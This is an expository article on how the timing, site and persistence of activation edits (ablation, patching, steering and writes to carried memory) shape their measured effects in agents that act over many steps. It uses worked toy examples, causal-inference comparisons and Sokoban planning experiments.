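# Timing and persistence of activation edits in agents that act over many steps

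## Agents, episodes and edits to a network's activity

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations, which it computes each time it runs. Its weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same from run to run. An activation edit is any change to the activations while the network runs that leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers use these edits to find out what inside a trained network drives its behavior. They change some of the activations, let the computation finish, and check whether the output changes.

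Researchers developed most of these methods on networks that give one answer to one input. An agent, such as a program that plays a game, moves a robot arm or carries out a task on a computer, acts many times, so anyone editing its activity has to choose when to make the edit as well as where. The edit can be made once, for a few steps or at every step, and it can change either activity that the network discards immediately or memory that the network will read again later.

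### Policies, steps and episodes

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes an agent that interacts with an environment outside it. The environment could be, for example, a five-by-five grid in which a wall fills the middle nine squares, leaving a ring of sixteen open squares. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach a goal in the top-right. It receives an observation (its own position and the goal's) and takes an action: up, down, left or right. The environment then moves the agent one square, unless a wall is in the way, and the next observation shows the new position.

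A step is one round of observation, action and response. The policy is the rule that turns the information available to the agent into an action, or into probabilities from which a program samples an action. In modern agents it is usually a neural network. An episode is one run, from the start until the agent reaches the goal or the step limit. The environment then returns to a starting position. Murphy notes that the agent typically resets its internal state too. An edit made in one episode therefore normally does not affect the next.

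Two eight-step routes lead to the goal in this grid. One goes up the left side and along the top, and the other goes along the bottom and up the right side. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) uses a similar test world. The researchers train a policy only to get from start to goal, then introduce a preference for one route afterwards.

The observations and actions of an agent built on a language model are mostly text, such as a request or error message it receives or a command it issues. The model produces this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens* that each run of the model produces a single token, which the program appends to the input before running the model again. One command may take dozens of runs, so an edit "at one step" can involve much more editing if "step" means a whole action than if it means one token.

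### What a network keeps between steps

In a feedforward policy, the action at step t depends only on the observation at step t, written a_t = π(o_t). Activity passes through the layers in sequence to produce the action. The network discards every activation before the next observation arrives, so all its activity is transient activation.

That is enough when the observation shows everything that matters, as it does in the ring, but often some of it is missing. Murphy describes a maze in which the agent sees only what is in front of it, so many places look alike but call for different actions. Suppose the color of a lamp beside the start square shows which way to turn at a fork ten squares further on. The lamp is out of sight at the fork, so a feedforward policy receives the same observation there whichever color the lamp had, and can only guess.

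One simple remedy is to feed the network its last few observations together, which is called frame stacking. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) points out that this captures only what lies within the fixed window, so four stacked frames don't help with a lamp the agent passed ten squares back. The saved frames are also inputs, not activations, so an edit inside the network does not alter them.

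A recurrent policy has a memory, the hidden state m_t, which it updates at every step. It computes the new state from the old state and the new observation, m_t = f(m_{t−1}, o_t), and computes the action from the new state, a_t = π(m_t). For the agent to turn correctly at the fork, m must differ between the two lamp colors at every step from the start square to the fork. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes the hidden state as a process coupled to the environment. The coupling runs both ways, because the state affects the action and the action affects the next observation. The hidden state is usually interpreted as a compressed summary of past observations that acts as an approximate belief about the current situation.

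*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agent's network has three recurrent layers, each with its own stored state, and runs three rounds of recurrent computation before every move. Its activity can therefore be edited at several points within a single step of the game.

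The transformer, the design behind current language models, retains earlier information differently. In each layer, it computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes the query as representing the information relevant to a token, the key as representing the information the token offers, and the value as the content it contributes. To process a new token, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens and of the token itself, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Because no token uses information from later positions, the keys and values of past tokens do not change as the text grows. The program stores them in the key-value cache, so at each run it processes only the newest token and adds its key and value to the cache.

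*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats the key-value cache as the model's memory state, which mediates future predictions, and the final-layer activity as a summary of the current step's computation. The final-layer activity is transient activation, while the cache is carried state, which is any activity that a network stores and reads again at later steps, whether a recurrent hidden state or a transformer's keys and values.

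An edit affects a recurrent network's hidden state and a transformer's key-value cache differently. A recurrent network rewrites its hidden state at every step, so an edit passes through the update rule repeatedly and may fade or grow. A transformer adds new entries to its cache without changing the old ones. Without edits, the cache only saves computation, since the same text and weights would produce the same keys and values again. After an edit, it can hold keys and values that the text alone would not reproduce.

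### Reading activity and editing it

Lincroft and colleagues divide the methods into observational ones, which read a network's internal state without altering it, and interventional ones, which modify an activation and measure how the output changes. The most common observational tool for agents is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on recorded activations. The probe scores each possible label k by taking the dot product w_k · g of a learned vector w_k and the activation vector g, then predicts the label with the highest score. Bush and colleagues use probes to test whether the Sokoban agent's stored state already indicates which direction the agent will later push a box off a given square.

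A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these methods, states that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property, or that the probed activity is necessary or sufficient for the behavior. For example, a probe might read the agent's column perfectly from the activity of a policy in the ring, even though the policy's choice of action depends on something else. Finding out whether the policy uses the probed activity requires editing that activity.

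Ablation, the least selective edit, removes information by setting some activations to zero or to their average over many inputs. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Either way, the edit removes everything the activations carried. For example, when a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the same activations may carry the facts that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark and that the landmark is the Colosseum. If ablating them makes the answer wrong, the result doesn't show which of these facts mattered.

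Patching, which replaces activity in one run with activity from another, is more selective. In Heimersheim and Nanda's procedure, the experimenter picks two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the activity at one chosen place with the saved activity. If the output shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", the activity at that place carries information about which landmark the sentence concerns. Both prompts are in English and concern landmarks, so those facts are held constant.

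The direction of copying determines what a patching experiment tests. Patching activity from a normal run into a spoiled one tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore the behavior. Patching from a spoiled run into a normal one tests whether the normal activity is necessary to maintain the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but spoiling A alone breaks the output. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone restores the output, but spoiling A alone does nothing. The second case occurs in real networks when researchers disable a main component and a backup takes over, which makes the main component look less important than it is. An agent can also compensate for a disturbance by acting to correct it at the next step.

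Steering adds a fixed direction to the activity instead of replacing it. The formula is one line:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation vector, v is the steering vector, α is a number that sets the strength, and h' is what the rest of the network receives. A negative α steers in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues describe the common way to compute v, which is to average the network's activity on examples that show the wanted behavior and subtract its average activity on examples that show the opposite.

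With an agent, questions of timing arise as soon as a steering vector is built. *Policy Gradient Steering* tests contrastive steering methods in its two-route world, using activity from successful trips along the wanted route as positive examples and activity from successful trips along the other route as negative examples. Every step in a trip gets the trip's label. In the ring, only the first of the eight steps involves a real choice of route, so a vector built this way would mix activity from that choice with activity from seven steps that just continue along the route.

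The formula also has no t in it, and researchers apply it on quite different schedules. *VIAS* (2026), which concerns steering language models toward several values at once, defines activation steering as an edit made for every token the model generates. *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses the same term for an addition made only at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way up the layers.

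### Why the moment of an edit matters for an agent

When a network produces a single output, the experimenter does not have to choose when to edit it. An image classifier, for example, runs once on a picture and gives a label. The experimenter can choose which layer to edit, but the edit has to happen during that one run, and it has nothing left to affect after the label is produced. The same is true of the Colosseum prompt if only the next word matters.

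A network can run many times without an edit in one run affecting later runs. Murphy describes a class of problems, called contextual bandits, in which the system's actions do not affect later states of the world. For example, a program might choose which advertisement to show on a web page. In this idealized setting, its choice does not determine which page the user looks at next. If the program also keeps no memory, an edit on the tenth page view does not affect the eleventh.

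An agent's action changes the world, and the changed world supplies the next observation. In Murphy's notation, the world's next state is w_{t+1} = M(w_t, a_t, ε_t), a function of its present state, the agent's action and some noise. In the ring example, suppose a feedforward policy follows the shortest path and goes up when the two routes tie. An experimenter edits the network's activity at the first step only, so that the agent goes right. By the second step the network is back to normal, but the agent is now one square along the bottom, seven steps from the goal if it continues and nine if it turns back. The unedited policy therefore continues along the bottom, so the edit changes the entire route even though no trace of it remains in the network.

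Now suppose the experimenter waits until the second step, when the agent has gone up one square, and pushes it down instead. The agent returns to the start square, goes up again, and reaches the goal by its usual route in ten steps instead of eight. Each edit lasted one step and changed one action. Because of the maze's layout, the first edit looks powerful and the second looks like a failure when they are judged by the route alone.

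Zhang and colleagues describe edits to activity as usually transient, unlike changes to the weights, which persist. The network is the same as before once the editing stops, but the edit's effects on the episode may persist. The survey defines the causal effect of an edit as F with the edit minus F without it, where F is a single measured output, such as the probability of a word. For an agent, F might be the probability of the next action or the outcome of the whole episode, and an edit can have a large effect on one and hardly any on the other.

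Methods developed for single outputs do not address this. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of model internals for relying on static, single-turn outputs, and *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) makes a similar criticism of work on isolated prompts and single steps.

The meaning of a result depends on whether the experimenter makes an edit once, repeats it, or stores it. A one-time edit happens at a single step. A sustained edit is repeated at every step of an episode or of part of one. A state write changes carried state, so the network reads the change at later steps even if the experimenter makes it only once. If a one-time edit leaves the agent's route unchanged, the edited activity may have nothing to do with the choice of route, or the network may have computed the same thing again a step later. If a sustained edit does change the route, it has done so while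 being applied at every step, and an edit of constant size does not adapt to a changing situation. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) raises this objection for robots.

A sustained edit is not always a fair substitute for changing the environment. Researchers often want to know what an agent would do if the goal were elsewhere, and they can either move the goal or hold the network's activity as though it had moved. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) uses both methods. In the ring, moving the goal to the bottom-right corner is a persistent environment change, which stays in place until something in the environment undoes it and is reflected in every later observation. An edit that makes the policy act as if the goal were there may send the agent along the same four squares, but the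 episode does not end when the agent arrives, because the goal is not in that corner.

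## What a one-time edit, a sustained edit and a state write each measure

The policy in the ring maze has no memory, so once the experimenter stops editing, the only trace of the edit is the square the agent stands on. Many agents do have a memory, so an edit can leave traces in both the agent's memory and its environment. The following notation distinguishes the two.

### The agent unrolled over time

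Let s_t be the state of the world at step t, x_t the observation, h_t the agent's carried state, z_t its transient activation and a_t its action. (The h in the steering formula stood for any activation. From here on, h_t means carried state only.) One step consists of five updates, in this order:

x_t = O(s_t)

h_t = H(h_{t−1}, x_t)

z_t = Z(h_t, x_t)

a_t = A(z_t)

s_{t+1} = S(s_t, a_t)

Drawing an arrow from each quantity to everything that depends on it directly, at every step, gives a causal graph of the agent unrolled over time. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021) uses almost the same graph for agents in small gridworlds, and there too the memory updates before the agent acts. Its graph has no separate z_t because its experiments change the environment and the agent's behavior, not the network's internals. It also puts all the randomness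 into a single seed, so a simulator can rewind an episode, change one thing and run it forward again with the same random draws.

An edit replaces one of these equations, at one step, with a value the experimenter picks. It can affect only what the arrows from the edited quantity lead to. The transient activation z_t has a single arrow, to the action, so an edit to it that doesn't change the action at that step cannot change anything later. Carried state has a second arrow, to h_{t+1}, so a write to it can leave the present action alone and still change one much later. In the maze with the colored lamp, overwriting the stored color halfway along the passage has no visible effect until the agent reaches the fork.

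Everything after step t depends on the past only through the agent's memory, h_t, and the state of the world, s_{t+1}. Once the editing stops, any remaining effect of the edit is therefore in the agent's memory, the world, or both.

### Schedule and site

The terms "one-time edit", "sustained edit" and "state write" come from two separate choices. The schedule is when the experimenter edits, which can be once, during a window, or at every step. The site is what the experimenter edits, either transient activation or carried state.

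A corridor small enough to work out by hand shows why the choices need separating. The goal is a long way to the right. The observation x is +1 when the goal lies to the right and −1 when it lies to the left. The agent's memory is a single number, m, which it updates by

m_t = 0.8 m_{t−1} + 0.2 x_t

and it then steps one square in the direction of m's sign. To choose the step, the network copies m into a transient activation and reads the sign of the copy. The goal has been on the right for a long time, so m = 1, and the agent stands on square 0.

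Suppose the experimenter sets the copy to −1 at the first step. The agent steps left. At the next step the network makes a fresh copy of m, which is still 1, and the agent goes right again. The edit costs one wrong step. Now suppose the experimenter sets m itself to −1, also once. The memory runs through −1, −0.6, −0.28 and −0.024 before it turns positive at +0.18, so the agent takes four wrong steps. The schedule is the same in both cases and only the site differs. The full grid looks like this:

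| Schedule | Copy of m set to −1 | m itself set to −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 1 wrong step | 4 wrong steps |
| Three steps in a row | 3 wrong steps | 6 wrong steps |
| Every step | every step wrong | every step wrong |

In the bottom row, the agent walks left for as long as the edit continues, whichever site the experimenter chose, so a fully sustained edit cannot show whether the edit changed the agent's memory. A release test can show this, because what the agent does after the edit stops depends on the site. The agent turns round at the next step if the experimenter was editing the copy, but takes three more steps left before turning round if the experimenter was holding m.

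Published methods differ in when they edit and for how long. *GAPS* (2026) describes standard steering methods as acting at every generation step. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a schedule that starts strong and fades, with strength α_t = α · (1/(1 + ωt))^k, where ω and k set how fast it falls. *REACT* (2026) edits at most once. After the model has reasoned for a while without edits, a gate uses its internal state at one point to determine whether a vector is added there. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) also injects a vector at one layer and one timestep, and varies the layer and the timestep separately.

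An edit's site is harder to identify from a method's description than its schedule. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) overwrites one neuron of a recurrent network's hidden state at a single time step, which is plainly a state write. *REACT*'s single addition to a transformer's activity at one token is also a state write, though it looks transient, because the layers above compute that token's keys and values from the edited activity and the program stores them. It may be only a partial write, meaning that it changes only some of what the model carries forward. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables* tests for this by replacing a transformer's newest hidden state with one from another sequence and checking whether the behavior that follows matches the other sequence. If it doesn't, earlier keys and values still matter and the write was partial.

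These choices can determine whether an edit appears to work at all. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) uses vectors that change the tense or aspect of a sentence, and applies them to the prompt or the generated text, at one token or several. On the same sentence, the same vector could succeed, do nothing or ruin the output, depending on where it was applied. Steering just before the verb worked best, while late or prolonged steering during generation caused changes of topic and degenerate text. The comparison used a small set of examples because it needed part-of-speech labels for every token.

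### Immediate effect, carry-over and whole-episode effect

The immediate effect of an edit is the change in the action at the edited step, given the same world and memory beforehand. Carry-over is the effect that remains after the editing has stopped, measured at each later step as the difference between the edited run and an otherwise identical run without the edit. The whole-episode effect is the difference in how the episode turns out, such as whether the agent reaches the goal and how long it takes.

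In the corridor, editing the copy once and writing to m once have the same immediate effect: the agent steps left instead of right. Each wrong step puts it two squares behind where it would have been. The edit causes one wrong step and the write causes four, so the agent reaches the goal two steps late after the edit and eight steps late after the write.

Measuring how much of an edit's effect carries over to later steps requires a paired run without the edit. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure this in world models, networks that predict what a game will show next given the player's action. Each prediction feeds into the next, so a correction can affect later predictions. At one step, they replace an activation with the one that the real observation would have produced, then let the model continue on its own. In one example from the platform game CoinRun, this patch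 raises the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy is 70.0% in the patched run and 61.3% in the unedited run, so 8.7 points of the benefit remain. Comparing the patched run only with the original 72.2% would miss this.

Yao and colleagues picked that event because it shows a clear repair followed by a decline, but the averages vary more. They compute one score for the edited prediction and another for the average gain over the steps that follow. The patch still helped over the next eight steps in all nine combinations of three world models and three games. For the model DIAMOND, as the window grew from one step to eight, the average later gain fell from 12.8 points to 10.8 on the survival game Crafter but rose from 6.0 to 9.0 on the pole-balancing task Cartpole. They also trained editors to make corrections without seeing the real observation. In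 four of the nine combinations, the best editor one step after the edit was not the best over eight steps, so an edit's immediate effect is a poor guide to its later effect, even within one kind of network.

### Fixed-state tests and free rollouts

In a fixed-state test, researchers put the agent in a chosen situation, edit its activations and record only its next action. In a free rollout, the edited agent keeps acting, and its actions change what it observes next.

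*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a fixed-state test that replaces the activity over an agent's last twelve or so reasoning tokens with activity from another run, then forces the agent to name its action. The action changed in 25.0% of pairs, and in 20.8% it changed to the action associated with the other run. Skipping part of one layer changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases, but that edit has no intended target, so the result shows only disruption.

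Language models allow something similar over a whole text. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) studies models that describe images, and feeds them a fixed response word by word instead of letting them write. Because the text is fixed, the paper can compare how two steering schedules change the probability of each word. Constant steering disturbs many words unrelated to the image, while a schedule that concentrates on words about objects disturbs fewer. Finding out how the response would have continued under either schedule requires a free rollout.

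In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) run both kinds of test on one edit. They fine-tune language models to work through a puzzle in which each move changes a state, and to write down the state after every move. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They flip the model's internal value for that bit at the token where it appears, but leave the printed token unchanged. Because the puzzle's rules are known, they can work out what should come next if the model now computes from the false value.

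With the correct text supplied up to that point, the model's next state followed the edited value 80% of the time in the first version of the puzzle and 91% in the second, against about 2% for random edits of the same rank. Changing the upcoming move changed the answer to match. This is good evidence that the edit supplied a state for the model to compute with, since the answer would not have changed with the move if the edit had only pushed the model toward one answer. When the model wrote its own text, it stayed on the edited branch for about 86% of items at each of the next three states in the second version. The effect was weaker in the first version, but still above chance.

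The two kinds of test can disagree sharply in the corridor. If the goal moves to the left (x = −1) while m starts at 1, the memory falls to 0.6, 0.28 and 0.024 before turning negative at −0.18, so the agent takes three more steps to the right and then turns round. A fixed-state test at the first step would show that moving the goal has no effect on the action, but a free rollout would show that it eventually determines where the agent goes.

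### Fixed and recomputed vectors

With a sustained edit, the experimenter must also choose whether to compute the vector once and reuse it or recompute it at every step.

The experimenter subtracts 2 to bring m from 1 to −1 at the first step. At each later step, the update moves m to −0.6, so subtracting 0.4 returns it to −1. An experimenter who reuses the original vector keeps subtracting 2 instead, and m goes to −2.6, then −3.88, and eventually settles near −9. The agent walks left under either edit, so an observer can't tell the two values of m apart from its behavior while the edits continue. After the edits stop, the agent takes three more wrong steps if m was at −1 and ten if it was near −9.

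If we leave out the large first push and instead subtract 0.4 from m at every step from the start, the memory runs through 0.6, 0.28, 0.024 and −0.18. These are the values it had when the goal moved, because changing x from +1 to −1 also lowers each update by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 only once doesn't change the agent's steps, and neither does subtracting it from the transient copy at every step, because 0.6 is still positive.

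The strength of a steering edit therefore means little without its schedule and site. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) looks for the strength at which steering starts to corrupt the text. For a Llama model, the largest factor it used was 3 when steering every token, 5 when steering every prompt token, and 80 when steering either the last prompt token alone or every output token. If a one-time edit and a sustained edit are compared at the same strength, one could have a mild effect while the other ruins the text.

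Some methods keep part of the vector fixed and recompute the rest. *SteerAct* (2026), which steers robots, uses directions chosen in advance and sets their strength at each decision from the activations so far.

### Brief edits with permanent results

In the corridor, the effect of the single write to m carries over through both the agent's memory and its position, but it fades only in memory. The gap between the edited and unedited memories is 2, then 1.6, then 1.28, shrinking by a fifth at each step. Once the edited agent is eight squares behind, it stays eight squares behind until the unedited agent reaches the goal.

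Yao and colleagues give the general condition for the influence of a small edit to fade. It fades geometrically if every step shrinks small disturbances by at least some fixed proportion. If some steps enlarge or rotate disturbances, the influence can persist, grow or reverse. In the corridor, the memory meets the condition for fading, but the agent's position does not.

A trapdoor that ends the episode can make the effect of a brief edit permanent. If the trapdoor is on square −3, the agent still reaches the goal after the one-time edit to the copy, because it only goes as far as −1 before turning round, and it arrives two steps late. After the single write to m, it falls on its third step. If the trapdoor is on −1 instead, the edit to the copy also makes the agent fall, even though the network is the same. A permanent result from a brief edit can therefore come from a long-lasting change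 inside the agent, or from a short-lived change at a point where a wrong step can't be undone. Sokoban has many such points, since a box pushed into a corner stays there.

### Crossing the runs

To find out whether an effect was carried by the agent's memory or by the world, an experimenter can stop the edited run and its paired unedited run at the same step and swap their memories. One new run then continues with the edited run's memory in the unedited run's world, and the other with the reverse.

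In the earlier example with a trapdoor on −3 and a single write to m, the edited agent has m = −1 and stands on −1 after its first wrong step. If we restore its memory to 1 at that point and leave it where it is, it walks back to 0 and on toward the goal. If we instead keep the edited memory and return the agent to 0, where it stood before the edit, it steps to −1, −2 and −3, and falls. The memory seems to account for the whole result.

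After one step, however, the unedited agent has moved from square 0 to +1. If the experimenter restores the world from the paired run, the agent with the edited memory walks from +1 to 0, −1 and −2, then turns round without falling. By this comparison, the fall requires both routes, the edited memory and the lost ground. A paper that uses this design needs to state whether "restored" means the world as it was before the edit or as it would be now without the edit.

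With the trapdoor on −1, the result changes again. The agent has already fallen by the time the experimenter crosses the runs, so restoring its memory doesn't change the outcome. But the edited memory also takes the agent to −1 in the restored world, from either starting square. The changed world and the edited memory are each sufficient, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit, where either of two components can produce the output.

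Yao and colleagues do this with their world models, restoring parts from the paired unedited run one step after the edit. They fix the player's actions in advance, so the edit can spread only through the model's predictions and memory. In DIAMOND, on Crafter, the later gain of 5.4 points almost vanished when they restored the newest predicted frame, but barely changed when they restored the three frames before it. In DreamerV3, which has a recurrent memory, one trained edit on Cartpole kept a gain of 4.95 points. Restoring the memory reduced that gain to 0.28, while restoring the newest sampled prediction reduced it only to 4.77. In STORM, which uses a transformer, restoring either part removed about half of the patch's gain on Cartpole. Restoring both parts recovered the unedited future exactly, as it must if nothing else carries information forward.

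They warn against reading too much into any one restoration. Combining a memory from one run with a prediction from another creates a hybrid state that the model might never reach by itself, and the mismatch alone can change what follows. To estimate how much, they repeated some restorations after random edits of the same size. In five of twelve comparisons, including both parts of STORM's result on Cartpole, restoring a part had a clearly different effect after the real edit than after the random one. The evidence for a particular route is weaker in the other seven.

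The split between memory and world can also mislead when agents store information in the world. Déletang and colleagues point out that an agent may store information in its surroundings, for example by where it stands, instead of in its network, and that observation alone cannot show which it is doing. They test for this by changing the suspected part of the environment mid-episode and checking whether the agent goes wrong. If it does, the "changed world" in a crossed run may contain information the agent stored there as well as its position.

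### Point and sustained treatments

James Robins described much of this problem in epidemiology in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986), which considers workers exposed to a hazard over many years. Disabled workers tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, and disability also raises their risk of death. A worker's health depends on past exposure and helps determine future exposure. Similarly, an agent's actions shape the observations that its later actions depend on.

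*Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a textbook that builds on that work, uses the example of an HIV treatment that a patient may or may not take each month for sixty months. The effect of treatment in one month is a different quantity from the effect of treatment in all of them. The effect of the treatment is defined only for a comparison between two specific strategies, such as "always treat" against "never treat", or "every other month" against "every month but the first". The same is true of edits. An eight-step episode allows 2^8 = 256 schedules for a single on-or-off edit, so a claim about "the effect of the edit" is incomplete unless it specifies the schedule and what it is compared with.

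A one-time edit resembles a point treatment, which is given at a single time. A sustained edit of fixed size resembles what Hernán and Robins call a static strategy, in which the treatment schedule doesn't depend on how the patient is doing. They contrast it with dynamic strategies, such as starting treatment when a patient's immune cell count drops.

The parallel works well for schedules but is of little use for describing the site of an edit. A painkiller and a vaccine can both be given as a single dose, but only the vaccine is likely to still have an effect a year later, and a record of who took what, and when, does not capture that difference.

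Medical researchers usually see one history per patient, often under a treatment that somebody chose for a reason, and most of their methods exist to cope with this. An experimenter with a simulator chooses the schedule and can run the same episode with and without the edit, using the same random seed. Confounding is then hardly an issue, but the experimenter risks studying a network in states it never enters. Hernán and Robins require positivity, which means that every treatment under study has some chance of occurring at each stage, given the patient's history so far. Activation edits need not meet this condition. Shih and colleagues measured two successful steering vectors from a widely used method. Each pushes a model toward doing a task, such as translation into Spanish, when the worked examples in its prompt have mismatched answers. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the median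 change in the network's activity when those answers are replaced with the correct ones. Scaled down to the size of that change, they did almost nothing. Effects that depend on such large edits are real, but they may reveal little about how the network normally produces the behavior.

### Holding a variable fixed

Physics offers a closer comparison for sustained edits. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) defines a perfect intervention as one that forces a variable to a constant value from the start and keeps it there. One example is a row of weights joined by springs, with friction. If one weight is held away from its resting place, the others settle into new positions. The experimenter can model this by adding a term κ(ξ − X) to the variable's equation, which pushes X back toward its target ξ, and then increasing κ without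 limit. The recomputed vector in the corridor works the same way, pushing by −2 and then −0.4 at every step.

Mooij and colleagues call a system stable if it settles into the same equilibrium from every starting state. A one-time write to a stable system just gives it a new starting state, so it has no long-run effect. Only a sustained edit can move the equilibrium. The corridor's memory is stable in this sense while the goal doesn't move, because m returns to 1 from both −1 and −9. Mooij and colleagues note that a description of the equilibrium alone leaves out the rate of convergence, among other information. That rate matters most for measuring carry-over because it determines how long the return takes.

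Holding a variable can also change which causes operate. In *Intervening and Letting Go* (2021), Naftali Weinberger describes a gas under a piston. If the piston is clamped, heating the gas raises its pressure. If the piston is released with a weight on top, heating the gas increases its volume, and the pressure ends up where it was. Weinberger argues that neither causal model is better, since each is right about its own setup. In *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (2025), Weinberger adds that the feedback mechanisms organisms use to regulate themselves do not hold their variables constant, so clamping a variable is different from regulating it. Similarly, while the experimenter holds m at −1 in the corridor, the agent walks left wherever the goal is, but it would be a mistake to conclude that this agent ignores the goal.

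The comparison with physical systems fails for the agent's position, which has no equilibrium to return to. Mooij and colleagues note a mild form of this problem in their own example. If the ends of the row of springs are free, the total momentum depends on how the system started, so the system no longer counts as stable. This is normal for agents. Episodes end after a limited number of steps, often before anything has settled, and a single move can change where they end.

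## Editing the plan held in a recurrent agent's memory

Sokoban suits the study of how long an edit lasts because the networks that play it well store something like a plan and carry it from move to move, and because some wrong moves cannot be undone. Two groups of researchers have edited that plan. One kept editing for most of each episode, and the other also tried stopping partway to see what the agent did next.

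### The DRC network and its memory

Both groups used a design called the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent layer with learned gates that control how much old information it keeps and how much new information it adds. A ConvLSTM applies the same small set of weights around every square of a grid, so its memory is laid out like the board. In the network that Bush and colleagues trained, the board is eight by eight, and each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, one per channel.

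Each layer carries two such grids forward, the cell state c and the hidden state, written q here because h_t already stands for everything the agent carries. One update is

c_new = f · c_old + i · j

q_new = o · tanh(c_new)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state the layer keeps, i is the new content, j sets how much of i the layer adds, and o sets how much of the result it passes on. The layer computes all four from the observation, its own previous hidden state and the hidden state it receives from another layer. Old information can therefore reach the new state directly, through f · c_old, or indirectly, through the effect of q_old on the gates and the new content.

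The network runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, at each step. In each tick it updates its three layers in turn, so it makes nine layer updates before every move. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick. The network keeps its memory after the move, so the first tick of each new step starts with the c and q from the previous step's last tick.

Unlike the maze with the colored lamp, Sokoban shows the agent the whole board at every step, so the network doesn't need memory to retain facts about the level. It mostly stores the results of earlier computation, which it could in principle repeat.

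That stored work affects play. In one set of levels from Bush and colleagues, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearer target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The researchers made the agent stand still for a few steps before letting it move. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without waiting, but when it was fourteen squares long, the agent had to wait three steps to do as well. The board doesn't change while the agent waits, so the improvement must come from memory.

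Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their DRC network sometimes gains extra time to plan by walking in a circle. The agent returns to its starting square without touching a box, then takes a different path. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels. When they replaced each cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent followed the same path afterwards for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels. A feedforward network could not change course this way, because it would receive the same board as input at the end of the circle and repeat it. They also trained a feedforward network, a ResNet, which almost never went in circles.

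### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two properties of each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, which way the next push will go. Each probe has five possible outputs: up, down, left, right and never. Its only input is the 32 cell-state numbers that one layer stores for that square.

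The vector a probe learns for each answer can also serve as a steering vector. To make the network represent a square as "never", the researchers add the "never" vector to the cell state at that square, with strength α = 1 in the main experiments.

The researchers built two kinds of level in which the agent normally takes a short route but could take a longer one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and two paths lead there. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either of two routes. In both kinds, they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector to the first square of the long one. They used the vectors for the agent's own movement in Agent-Shortcut levels and the vectors for pushes in Box-Shortcut levels.

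The "never" edit continued at every step until the episode ended, but the direction edit stopped once the agent had stepped onto the marked square or, in the Box-Shortcut levels, had pushed the box off it.

An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the whole level by the longer route. For comparison, the researchers repeated the experiment with vectors of similar size from randomly initialized probes. The table gives the average success rate and standard deviation over five trained or five random probes.

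| Edited layer | Agent-Shortcut, trained | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (± 0.5) | 33.7% (± 32.7) | 56.2% (± 1.4) | 31.5% (± 13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1% (± 1.9) | 29.8% (± 36.8) | 72.7% (± 1.1) | 30.9% (± 25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (± 0.0) | 27.8% (± 37.9) | 80.6% (± 2.4) | 4.1% (± 5.4) |

The Agent-Shortcut figures are higher, but the Box-Shortcut result at layer 3 is better evidence because random vectors hardly ever worked there, while the trained ones worked four times out of five. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the five success rates for random vectors averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, which is possible only if at least one rate was above two-thirds. So at least one set of random vectors sent the agent the long way in most of the levels, presumably because disturbing the short path at every step can be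 enough to keep the agent off it.

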